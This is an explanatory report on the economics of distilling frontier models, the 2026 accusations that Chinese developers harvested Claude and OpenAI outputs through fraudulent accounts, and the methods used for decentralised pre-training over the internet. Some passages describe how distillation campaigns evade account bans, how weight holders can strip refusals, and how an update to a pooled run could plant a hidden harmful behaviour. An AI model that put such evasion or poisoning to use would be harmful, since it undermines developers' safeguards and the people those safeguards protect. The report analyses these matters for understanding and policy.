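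Distillation can work with very little text if the student model is already strong. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. A thousand examples cannot teach much mathematics, so Qwen2.5 probably learned the mathematics in pre-training and learned from the examples to reason at length before answering.

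An earlier study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), tested weak student models by training them to imitate ChatGPT in much the same way as Alpaca. Human raters at first thought the imitations' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. But on tasks that the copied answers did not cover, the imitations did little better than the base models they started from. They reproduced ChatGPT's confident, orderly style but not its factual accuracy. Adding more copied answers helped much less than starting from a larger base model.

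Even a capable student may not suit a particular teacher. According to *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a correct reasoning trace can be of little use to a student that cannot follow its intermediate steps. The paper proposes testing this by showing the student part of a correct solution and measuring how often it can finish the rest. Lambert describes the same difficulty in practice in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*: teams that build open collections of reasoning traces have found it very hard to switch to the strongest teachers, and a smaller model often teaches better. Someone with access to the best model may therefore still need months of experiments to make good use of it.

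### When distillation beats ordinary training

The most careful measurements concern distillation in pre-training, where the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Most of the team worked at Apple, which uses distillation to make small models. They found that they could predict a student's error in predicting text with a formula of this form:

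L_S = L_T + k × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

L_S is the student's error, L_T the teacher's, N_S the student's parameter count and D_S the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the experiments. The factor k depends on the teacher's error and on how well the student would have done with ordinary training. Once the teacher's error is known, the teacher's size and the amount of text it trained on make no further difference.

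As the teacher improves, L_T falls but k rises, because the teacher becomes harder for the student to imitate. Beyond some point the rise in k outweighs the fall in L_T, and a better teacher produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference in the two models' ability to learn, and a difference in size is only one example of this.

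They also compared the compute needed for distillation with the compute needed for ordinary training. In rounded form, the total for distillation is

C ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

where N_T and D_T are the teacher's parameters and training tokens. The three terms cover training the student, running the teacher to get its probabilities and training the teacher. If the developer has to pay for all three and wants only one student, ordinary training always gives a better model for the same compute. Distillation is worthwhile if the teacher already exists or will have other uses.

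Distillation favours a latecomer because someone else has already trained the teacher. But with enough compute or training text, a student trained in the ordinary way matches the best distilled student of the same size, and larger students need more compute to reach that point. Distillation therefore helps most when a group has little compute for the size of model it wants.

Busbridge and colleagues measured how well the student predicted ordinary web text, which it could have learned from directly, so we can't use their results to estimate how much reasoning traces save. A strong model's reasoning traces contain long worked solutions that are rare on the web, so a student may benefit from them even when it has plenty of compute.

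### The price of four billion tokens

DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged around 5,000 tokens, or about 4 billion tokens in total. Suppose a group wants to use the same amount of text to teach reasoning to an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The teacher's text would cost $40,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, or $200,000 at $50 per million.

Training the student once through that text takes 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion operations, or 7.7e20 FLOP, about 26,000 times less compute than the reference run of 2e25 FLOP. Eight H100s working at 40% of their top speed would finish in less than three days. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the training costs about $1,600. The text costs many times more.

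As with Alpaca, these costs exclude pre-training the base model. Alibaba reports training Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.5e24 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter version. That is 4,500 times the compute of the distillation run and about a sixth of the compute of the reference run. At the same rental price, it would cost around $7 million.

Distillation's savings across the whole of training, including pre-training, are harder to estimate. In Epoch AI's comparison, R1's students needed several times less pre-training compute than other models to reach a given score on GPQA, and multiple orders of magnitude less on MATH. Broader comparisons show smaller savings. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, and distillation was only part of how it was trained. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer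 parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, but the mini models do much worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad set of abilities several-fold, but probably less than tenfold. A factor of 3 to 6 would fit that evidence and reduce the reference run to between 3e24 and 7e24 FLOP. Unlike the annual rates for algorithms and chips, this factor does not compound. A better teacher model next year sets a new target for its students but provides a similar saving, so the saving should be counted only once, however many years have passed. For someone who wants one narrow ability and already has a good base model, the saving can be a hundredfold or more.

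### Anthropic's evidence against Chinese developers

In 2026 these estimates became part of a dispute between the United States and China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In the same month, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had been systematically collecting outputs from OpenAI's models.

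Lambert estimated that the exchanges attributed to MiniMax and Moonshot contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The fine-tuning collection for Olmo 3 held about 20 billion tokens, so the exchanges were enough to improve a model's post-training substantially. The total is still small next to pre-training. Training a model with 32 billion active parameters on all of these tokens would take at most 7.7e22 FLOP, less than half a percent of the reference run. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter to its next model.

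Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gave much larger numbers. It named seven Chinese developers and counted the exchanges for five of them, totalling about 190 million. The counts cover periods of different lengths, so the table also gives daily averages, calculated as if the campaigns from May to July lasted all 92 days.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
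|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

An exchange with Claude does not always become a training example. Anthropic reports that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. It also reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of these for training. Alibaba used Claude partly to help build its training systems, which is a different kind of help from distillation.

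Anthropic is well placed to know who used its models, and it describes some of its evidence, such as account records that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But outsiders cannot check those records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and its February announcement used the findings to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. Its counts are first-hand evidence of large-scale collection, but they do not measure how much the resulting models improved.

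The US government made that further claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and call distillation "the critical core" of these companies' development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is weak evidence for that conclusion, since a company may collect billions of tokens because they are cheap, even if each billion adds little.

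Some of the agencies' dates also conflict with the models' release dates. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have meant the later updates that DeepSeek published under the V3 name, but then the period they give is wrong.

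They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. At $10 per million tokens, even 100 billion tokens would have added only $1 million. The experiments and failed runs that such figures usually leave out probably cost far more.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

The sharpest disagreement was over Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026 with a promise to release its weights. Willison (2026) noted in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* that in Moonshot's own tests, K3 performed worse than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but mostly better than the two companies' previous models.

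Six days later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. The Treasury Secretary had already raised the possibility of sanctions. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations "entirely unfounded", according to Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5*.

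Researchers outside the company objected that Kratsios had not justified the claim, and that a model's output is not copyrighted. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who pointed out that Fable had become public only on 1 July and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days.

Xian's dates make it very unlikely that Fable contributed to K3's pre-training, since a model of that size takes far longer than two weeks to train. Fable could still have contributed at the end of post-training, because fine-tuning on a few billion tokens can take only days. Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot did distil Claude, probably including a good deal of Fable, but calls this "nothing close to the whole story" (*On Kimi K3*).

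Anthropic's account is narrower than the government's. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Fable data to train K3. In a report that month, Anthropic attributed 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, but said most went to its Opus models and did not connect K3 with Fable.

Public evidence suggests that K3 learned from Claude in some form. Users have reported K3 introducing itself as Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* mentions a study by Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that reached the same conclusion by probing how the model identifies itself. Such answers are hard to explain unless text by or about Claude was in the training data. They don't show which Claude model produced the text or how much there was. They also don't show whether Moonshot collected it on purpose, because conversations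 with Claude also circulate on the web.

K3 would have been a strong model even without distillation from Claude. Mowshowitz reports that a preliminary score put it exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, and that its practical performance is roughly what its size would suggest. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips. If he is right about the chips, they explain part of K3's strength, and distillation explains less of it.

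Chinese commentators also question why the United States raised the subject. A research centre at Fudan University argues that Washington has used the issue of distillation to align Congress, federal agencies and American companies behind a common agenda. That may be true, but it isn't evidence against Anthropic's counts. Copying also happens in the other direction. Thinking Machines, an American company, used text from Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This was legal because K2.5 is an open-weight model.

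### How much Chinese models owe to distillation

The independent estimates give distillation a much smaller role than the agencies' "critical core". Epoch AI guesses that, for a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute, distillation narrows the gap several-fold without closing it. A fourfold saving, for example, would still leave the developer at a 2.5-fold disadvantage. Lambert accepts that distillation helps companies catch up quickly in areas where they have no training pipeline of their own, but doubts that it is crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training.

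Lambert and the blogger beren (2026, *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*) both say that distilled text now serves mainly as a starting point, showing a model roughly how to approach a kind of task. Most of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts of its own and an automated check rewards the successful ones. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert concludes that distillation has been losing importance as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

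beren also asks what would happen if Chinese companies lost access to American models. He points out that China has plenty of experts who could write training examples, and suspects that companies use other models' outputs because hiring people is slower and far more expensive. On this view, cutting off access would raise costs and cause some delay, but the companies would still be able to build good models.

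Lambert and beren know the work first-hand, but they also have a stake in it. Lambert builds open models with synthetic data, and beren writes that his company, Zyphra, also distils. Anthropic reports that distillation in its own research gave significant gains in reasoning and coding with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. Lambert's estimate of the quantities of data supports a real gain in post-training. No public experiment has trained the same large model with and without the disputed data, so the size of the gain remains a matter of judgement.

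### Whether safeguards carry over

Anthropic argued in February that distilled models were unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, and in September it said that the safeguards do not transfer. Whether this is right depends on the safeguard. Some are separate systems, such as the classifiers that screen requests and the checks that lead a company to ban an account. These run on the developer's servers and are not part of the model's answers, so a student cannot acquire them by training on those answers.

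A model's own habit of refusing dangerous requests is different, because a student can learn it from examples like any other behaviour. In *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, K3 matched Claude's safety profile on the questions tested, although it did not write in Claude's voice. Leading Western models also matched that profile, so Moonshot may have trained K3 to behave this way without copying Claude. Still, the result shows that a model suspected of distillation is not necessarily reckless by default. But a developer who collects only answers on coding or mathematics gives the student few refusals to learn from, and anyone who holds the weights can later train the refusals away.

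Distillation may transfer dangerous abilities more easily than refusal behaviour. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, distilling a frontier model improved the student's performance on dangerous tasks in biology and cyber security, even when the copied exchanges contained little about either. This is plausible because general reasoning is useful in both fields, but Anthropic did not publish the experiments. Safeguards on the teacher can still limit the most direct copying. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to collect answers on cyber security from Fable but gave up after the model's safeguards degraded the results.

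### Why students seldom pass their teachers

Under Busbridge and colleagues' formula, a student with unlimited parameters and text would have exactly its teacher's error, but some students in their experiments did slightly better than their teachers. Commercial models have done this too. Lambert recalls a time when Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and credits this largely to good distillation within Anthropic.

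A student model can outperform its teacher when the developer adds something the teacher did not supply. If a problem has a checkable answer, the developer can discard the teacher's mistakes and train only on its correct answers. The student can then improve through reinforcement learning, but it has to learn from its own attempts, which another company's answers cannot replace. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute in this stage. A developer that wants to outperform the teacher therefore needs much of the compute and engineering that distillation let it avoid earlier.

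Timing also favours the leader. A teacher model has to exist before anyone can copy it. Epoch AI points out that a follower who then starts a three-month training run gives the leaders three more months to advance. Followers can shorten the delay by switching to a newer teacher during a project. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

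Leading companies also distil their own models, and they can use unreleased models as teachers. They can also keep their best models from the public, but they then lose the revenue those models would bring in. Anthropic reports that it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is available to the general public.

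## How a model can be trained over ordinary internet connections

A group that cannot copy a suitable model, or that wants a base model of its own, has to pre-train one. This normally takes thousands of chips in one place, joined by very fast cables. The main technical obstacle to pre-training on machines with many different owners is the slow internet connections between them.

The simplest way to share the work is data parallelism. Each machine holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and processes its own part of every batch of text. It then calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how to change that parameter to reduce the error. After every batch, the machines must average their gradients and all make the same change, so that the replicas stay identical.

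Links between servers in a data centre carry tens of gigabytes a second, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the startup Pluralis Research. A home connection typically uploads about 60 megabits (7.5 megabytes) a second, which is thousands of times slower.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean for DeepSeek-V3. The model has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million.

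number of updates = 14.8 trillion / 63 million ≈ 235,000

time per update = 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

The factor of 2 is there because each machine has to send a full set of numbers and receive one. At 8 days each, 235,000 updates take about 5,000 years, not counting computing time. Halving the length of each number to 16 bits would still leave 2,500 years.

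DeepSeek-V3 is an especially hard case because it is a mixture-of-experts model. It computes with only 37 billion parameters per token, but the machines have to exchange gradients for all 671 billion. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes on the same connection, a model could have only about 600 million parameters.

### Exchanging updates less often

The most direct remedy is to let each replica train alone for a while. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, showed at Google DeepMind that this works for language models. In their method, every replica starts a round with the same parameters θ. Replica i takes H ordinary training steps, called inner steps, on its own share of the text and ends with parameters θ_i. The k replicas then average how far they have moved:

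Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ − θ_i)

They treat Δ as if it were one large gradient and use it to take a single outer step:

m_new = β × m + Δ

θ_new = θ − α × (Δ + β × m_new)

Here α sets the size of the step. The momentum m is a running total of the changes in earlier rounds, and β, a number below 1, makes older rounds count for less. If the replicas have changed in the same direction for several rounds, momentum moves the shared model further in that direction. All replicas then start the next round from θ_new.

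With H = 500, the 235,000 exchanges in Epoch AI's example fall to 470, and the 5,000 years fall to about ten.

Whether DiLoCo lowers a model's quality depends on the method it is compared with. Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters in three ways, using the same compute each time, and measured its perplexity, a form of prediction error (lower is better). Eight replicas that exchanged updates every 500 steps reached 15.02. Ordinary data parallelism reached 15.30 in the same number of steps. A single replica that took eight times as many steps reached 14.72. DiLoCo was therefore a better way to use eight machines at once than enlarging the batch, but training one replica for longer produced a better model with the same compute.

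Less frequent exchanges also made the model worse, with perplexity 2.9% higher when the replicas exchanged updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50. Going from 8 replicas to 64 took eight times the compute but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. The final result was about the same whether the replicas trained on similar or different kinds of text, which is useful if contributors bring their own data. The largest model in these experiments had 400 million parameters, so the results are weak evidence about a model a thousand times that size.

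### Making each exchange smaller

Ten years is still too long, because DiLoCo sends a number for every parameter in each exchange. Quantisation shortens those numbers. INTELLECT-1 used 8 bits per number instead of 32, and later methods use 4 or even 2. With 2 bits, each number can take only four values, and the sender includes a short table listing them.

Sparsification goes further and sends only some of the entries, usually the largest. DeMo, an optimiser from the company Nous Research, works this way and lets small changes accumulate until they are large enough to send. But the machines still have to exchange updates after every training step.

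Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, combined rare exchanges, quantisation and sparsification in a method called SparseLoCo. Each replica trains alone and calculates its change Δ = θ − θ_i, as in DiLoCo. It also keeps a buffer e of changes that it has not yet sent. It then calculates

S = Q(Top-k(β × e + Δ))

e_new = β × e + Δ − S

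where Top-k keeps the k largest entries, Q quantises them and S is the message that the replica sends. Every replica averages the messages from all participants and subtracts α times that average from θ.

The buffer provides what researchers call error feedback. Suppose a parameter changes by 1 unit in every round, only changes above 5 units are large enough to send, and β is 0.95. The amount waiting in the buffer grows from 1 to 1.95, 2.85, 3.71 and 4.52, and in the sixth round the replica sends 5.3 units at once, slightly less than the 6 units of total change.

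*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion parameters. The team divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest entries from each block. Each entry took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrank from 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × 14 = 896 bits, a 146-fold reduction (73-fold compared with 16-bit numbers). For the whole model, one upload fell from 288 gigabytes to about 2 gigabytes. At 110 megabits a second, that takes 2.4 minutes instead of 5.8 hours.

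Downloading takes longer because each replica chooses different entries, so every participant has to fetch everyone else's message. The amount each one downloads grows with the number of participants. With 20 participants, it is about 37 gigabytes, which takes ten minutes at 500 megabits a second.

Lidin and colleagues give 110 and 500 megabits a second as the limits on each participant's connection, but they also report that exchanges took only 70 seconds on average, which is inconsistent with those speeds. The figures would roughly agree if the speeds were in megabytes, in which case the participants may have had connections eight times faster than the paper states. If the stated speeds are right, machines that compute for 20 minutes between exchanges would be idle for at least a third of the time, not the 5.5% that the paper implies.

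To measure how much compression reduces quality, Sarfi and colleagues trained a model with 512 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, using eight replicas and several methods. The loss in the table is the model's prediction error, and the total upload is the size of one exchange times the number of exchanges.

| Method | Entries sent | Size of one exchange | Exchanges | Total upload | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
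| Ordinary data parallelism | All | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2.5 TB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | All | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

On a small model, SparseLoCo nearly matched ordinary training with almost 900 times less traffic when it sent 3.12% of the entries in each update. When it sent 0.78%, the loss was 0.10 higher than in ordinary training, or about 10% more perplexity. Covenant-72B sent 1.56%, between these two settings, but exchanged updates every 30 steps, while the small model exchanged them every 15.

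Surprisingly, SparseLoCo reached a lower loss than DiLoCo while sending a small fraction of the data. Sarfi and colleagues think the buffer serves the same purpose as DiLoCo's momentum, since both carry changes over from earlier rounds. Without momentum, DiLoCo's loss rose from 2.76 to 2.87. Adding Top-k to DiLoCo while keeping the shared momentum gave poor results, so SparseLoCo replaces the momentum with the buffer. The largest model in their comparisons had 2 billion parameters. Several of the researchers work at Covenant AI, which trained Covenant-72B.

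### Training while the updates travel

Machines waste time if they stop and wait for an exchange, however small it is. The machines training INTELLECT-1 computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for about 7. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes how to avoid much of this waiting by dividing the parameters into groups and synchronising them at different times while training continues. Epoch AI calculates that if INTELLECT-1's exchange had run alongside the 38 minutes of computing, the connections could have been about five times slower without causing any delay.

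The difficulty is that the averaged parameters arrive after the replica has moved on. Suppose a parameter has the value 10 when an exchange begins, the average across replicas is 12, and the replica's own training has raised its value to 11 by the time the average arrives. Replacing 11 with 12 would erase what the replica learned in the meantime. Pluralis instead adds the difference between the average and the old value:

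θ_new = θ_now + (average − θ_old)

In the example this gives 11 + (12 − 10) = 13, so the replica keeps its own progress and moves towards the others. The correction is still slightly out of date, because the other replicas have kept training too. In Pluralis's main run, an exchange could last as long as five training steps.

That run also shows how far replicas can drift apart. Its replicas averaged only 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps. Avraham and colleagues found that the replicas typically differed from one another by slightly more than their shared average moved between checkpoints. They suggest that averaging every 10 steps might work better, which would keep the replicas closer together but double the traffic.

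A later Google paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), addresses how to keep such runs going when parts of the system fail. Epoch AI notes that companies such as Google are interested in these methods partly because they help with failures and make older hardware useful again.

### Splitting the model between machines

In all the methods described so far, every participant has to hold a full copy of the model. Training usually stores at least four numbers per parameter: the parameter itself, its gradient and two running averages that the optimiser uses. At 32 bits per number, a 72-billion-parameter model needs about 1.2 terabytes of memory, while a good consumer graphics card has only 24 to 32 gigabytes. Each participant in Covenant-72B had to provide at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips.

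Pipeline parallelism lowers this barrier by dividing the model into stages. One machine holds the first few layers and passes its results, called activations, to a machine that holds the next few. After the last stage, gradients travel back along the same chain. Each participant needs only enough memory for one stage, so the model can be larger than any one participant's machine could hold.

Slow connections are also less of a problem for larger models in this arrangement. A model's width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token between layers. A machine sends that many numbers per token to the next stage, but the computing in each of its layers is proportional to the square of the width. Doubling the width doubles the traffic and quadruples the computing, so the connection has twice as long to carry each number. "SWARM Parallelism", a 2023 paper on running pipelines on unreliable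 machines, calls this the square-cube law.

Data parallelism lacks this advantage because update size and the computation per batch both grow with the number of parameters. But pipelines lose some of their advantage when a larger model needs more stages, since each stage adds another trip across the network.

Pipelines also exchange data far more often than DiLoCo does. Pluralis-8B, which Pluralis trained with its Agora system, has a width of 5,120 and processes passages of 4,096 tokens. For each passage, 4,096 × 5,120 numbers, or 671 megabits, cross each boundary between stages. Receiving them takes 3.4 seconds at 200 megabits a second, the slowest download speed that Pluralis accepted. A typical contributor's machine needed only about 0.3 seconds to compute its share of a passage, so without compression it would have spent most of its time waiting.

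Pluralis compressed the activations 100-fold by changing the model. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum carried through the network. Pluralis restricted the outputs of all layers to vary in the same 51 or so directions, instead of 5,120, so their sum can vary only in those directions too. For each token, the sending machine subtracts the part of the sum that the receiver already has and sends one coordinate per direction. The receiver then reconstructs the full sum exactly.

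Nothing is lost in transmission, but the restriction limits what the model can learn. Pluralis-8B has the shape of a 12-billion-parameter model but only 8.6 billion trainable parameters. Avraham and colleagues compared it with a model trained in a single cluster and found only a small gap in training loss. However, the cluster model had the same restriction, so that gap doesn't include the effect of compression on learning. In a shorter test with about 1 billion parameters, the restricted model matched a centralised run over about 10,000 steps, which suggests that this effect may be small.

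Once the activations were compressed, bandwidth was no longer the limit. Among machines that met the 200-megabit minimum, those with faster connections did no more work. Machines with longer network delays did less work, with a drop of about 40% from the shortest delays to the longest, although they also tended to have slower graphics cards. Compression cannot remove the time a signal takes to travel between distant machines.

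Splitting the model also affects who ends up with it. A participant in Covenant-72B held the full weights throughout the run, but a contributor to Pluralis-8B held only one stage. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the complete weights, and present this as a way for contributors to earn money from a model they own together. However, Pluralis itself ran machines at every stage, so it could have assembled the whole model.

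### Why reinforcement learning suits pooled machines

Pooled machines can also do the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. Generating the model's attempts at a problem requires only inference and no gradients, so many poorly connected machines can do it while a few well-connected ones update the weights.

An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes as plain text, which a home connection uploads in a fraction of a second. Downloads are much larger, because the machines generating the attempts need the updated weights. For a model with 32 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, the weights total 64 gigabytes and take 17 minutes to download at 500 megabits a second. A machine that had to stop and wait for each new version would spend much of its time downloading.

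Asynchronous reinforcement learning lets a machine keep generating attempts with an older version of the model while it waits for the new one. According to Epoch AI, the older version is often two to five updates behind. Developers then train the model partly on attempts that its current version might not make, which makes each update a little less accurate. A few updates change a model only slightly, so a short delay does little harm, but the mismatch grows with the delay.

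Generating attempts also takes more chip time than learning from them, because models write one token at a time and the chip must read the weights from memory again for each token. Some attempts are useless for training, because the update compares several attempts at the same problem and the model learns nothing if they all receive the same score. Prime Intellect discarded such groups when it trained INTELLECT-2, so the network had to generate more attempts for every update. More than 800 nodes took part, and generation used four times as much compute as training, so about 80% of the compute could come from machines that never exchanged a gradient.

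INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Pooled machines can improve a base model in this way, but someone still has to pre-train that model first. Each machine that generates output also needs enough memory to run the model, unless several machines split it between them as a pipeline, as in Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 project.

### Machines that leave, fail or cheat

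Volunteers switch off their computers, connections drop, and some participants may send false updates to collect a reward without doing the work. A data centre can replace a failed chip and restart from a saved copy, but a public network loses machines too often to restart after each loss. Pluralis-8B, for example, had 607 departures in 40 days.

Covenant AI kept spare participants to cover departures. An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and it used at most 20, so a spare participant could quickly replace anyone who left. All participants computed for 20 minutes per round, so a slow machine did less work but did not delay the others.

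To decide which updates to use, Covenant AI relied on a system called Gauntlet, which runs on the Bittensor blockchain and rewards participants for useful work. A validator tests an update on a small batch of text:

score = loss before the update − loss after the update

A useful update lowers the loss and gets a positive score. Testing every participant in every round would take a lot of compute, so the validator tests a few at a time and keeps a long-term ranking. It also runs quick checks on every participant, such as whether their replica is synchronised with the shared model.

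A participant could still cheat by copying someone else's update. Gauntlet therefore assigns text to each participant and checks whether the update improves the model more on that text than on other text. Honest training should help more on the assigned text, so an update that helps more on other text gets a negative score. The system also scales updates according to the median size in the round, which prevents one participant from dominating the average with an enormous update, whether through malice or a fault.

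These protections waste some compute. On average, the shared model used 16.9 of the 24.4 updates submitted in a round, leaving about 30% unused. The protections could also let through an update that teaches the model a hidden harmful behaviour, because Gauntlet rewards better text prediction and the update could score well by improving prediction slightly. Limiting the size of each update makes this slower but doesn't rule it out.

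Pluralis relied more on controlling who could join. Its admission server checked that each machine was running an unmodified copy of the software and had adequate hardware and a fast enough connection. The server gave approved machines a signed credential, which other machines checked before communicating with them.

Once training began, coordinating programs called trainers sent each passage through one machine per stage. They gave more work to faster machines and skipped those that did not respond. Each backward pass had to use the same machines as its forward pass, because replicas of a stage differ slightly between rounds of averaging. In a 1-billion-parameter test, sending the backward pass to other replicas left the training loss about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps. That increase is large compared with those caused by any method in Sarfi and colleagues' experiments.

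New contributors also needed time before their work counted towards the run. The weights for a contributor's stage were usually out of date by the time it had downloaded them. The contributor then spent 400 training steps receiving averages from the other replicas and another 100 preparing its optimiser. At about 50 seconds a step, this took roughly seven hours, so someone who offered a computer only overnight would contribute almost nothing.

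Failures during averaging do more lasting harm than failures during ordinary computing, because replicas that miss an average drift away from the rest. When Avraham and colleagues deliberately caused such failures, learning slowed markedly while fewer than about 85% of the expected participants completed each round. It recovered after the faulty machines left. In the public run, a machine that failed two of any three consecutive rounds removed itself. Pluralis let only its own machines calculate the averages, because if one of those had failed, it would have affected every replica in the stage. The run therefore could not have continued without Pluralis, even though contributors supplied much of the computing.

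## Judging the decentralised training runs so far

Four questions help to judge a decentralised training run: how much compute it used, how good a model it produced for that compute, who contributed the machines, and what remained under one organisation's control. A run can break a record on one of these counts and be ordinary on the others.

Four pre-training runs provide most of the evidence. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024, and Nous Research trained Consilience 40B over its own network, Psyche, in 2025. Covenant AI described Covenant-72B in March 2026. Pluralis trained Pluralis-8B between 14 May and 23 June 2026.

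| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Training compute | 6e22 FLOP | 2.9e23 FLOP | 4.8e23 FLOP | 3.1e22 FLOP |
| Who could join | Approved participants | Approved participants | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone whose machine passed automatic checks |
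| Machines at one time | Up to 14, with eight H100s each | A changing group | Up to 20 per update, with at least eight B200s each | About 60 from contributors and 44 from Pluralis, with one graphics card each |
| Connections | Typical internet speeds | Internet | Stated limits of 500 megabits a second down and 110 up | At least 200 megabits a second down, median 703 |

### How much compute the runs used

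The compute figures for the first three models come from the formula 6 × N × D. Pluralis measured its own total, which is slightly higher than the 2.6e22 FLOP the formula gives. Covenant-72B used the most compute, but only about 1/42 of the reference run's 2e25 FLOP. It used somewhat less than Chinchilla, which one company had trained four years earlier.

Lidin and colleagues called Covenant-72B the largest decentralised pre-training run to date. They may be right, but Epoch AI had estimated that the largest runs of 2025, including Consilience, used between 6e22 and 6e23 FLOP, and the top of that range exceeds Covenant-72B's compute. Training on Consilience's 1.2 trillion tokens accounts for only about half of 6e23 FLOP. Pluralis-8B came later than Covenant-72B but used about a sixteenth of the compute.

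These totals include only the computation that went into the finished model. If the 30% of updates that Covenant AI did not use each took as much computation as the others, the participants performed about 7e23 FLOP to get 4.8e23 FLOP of training.

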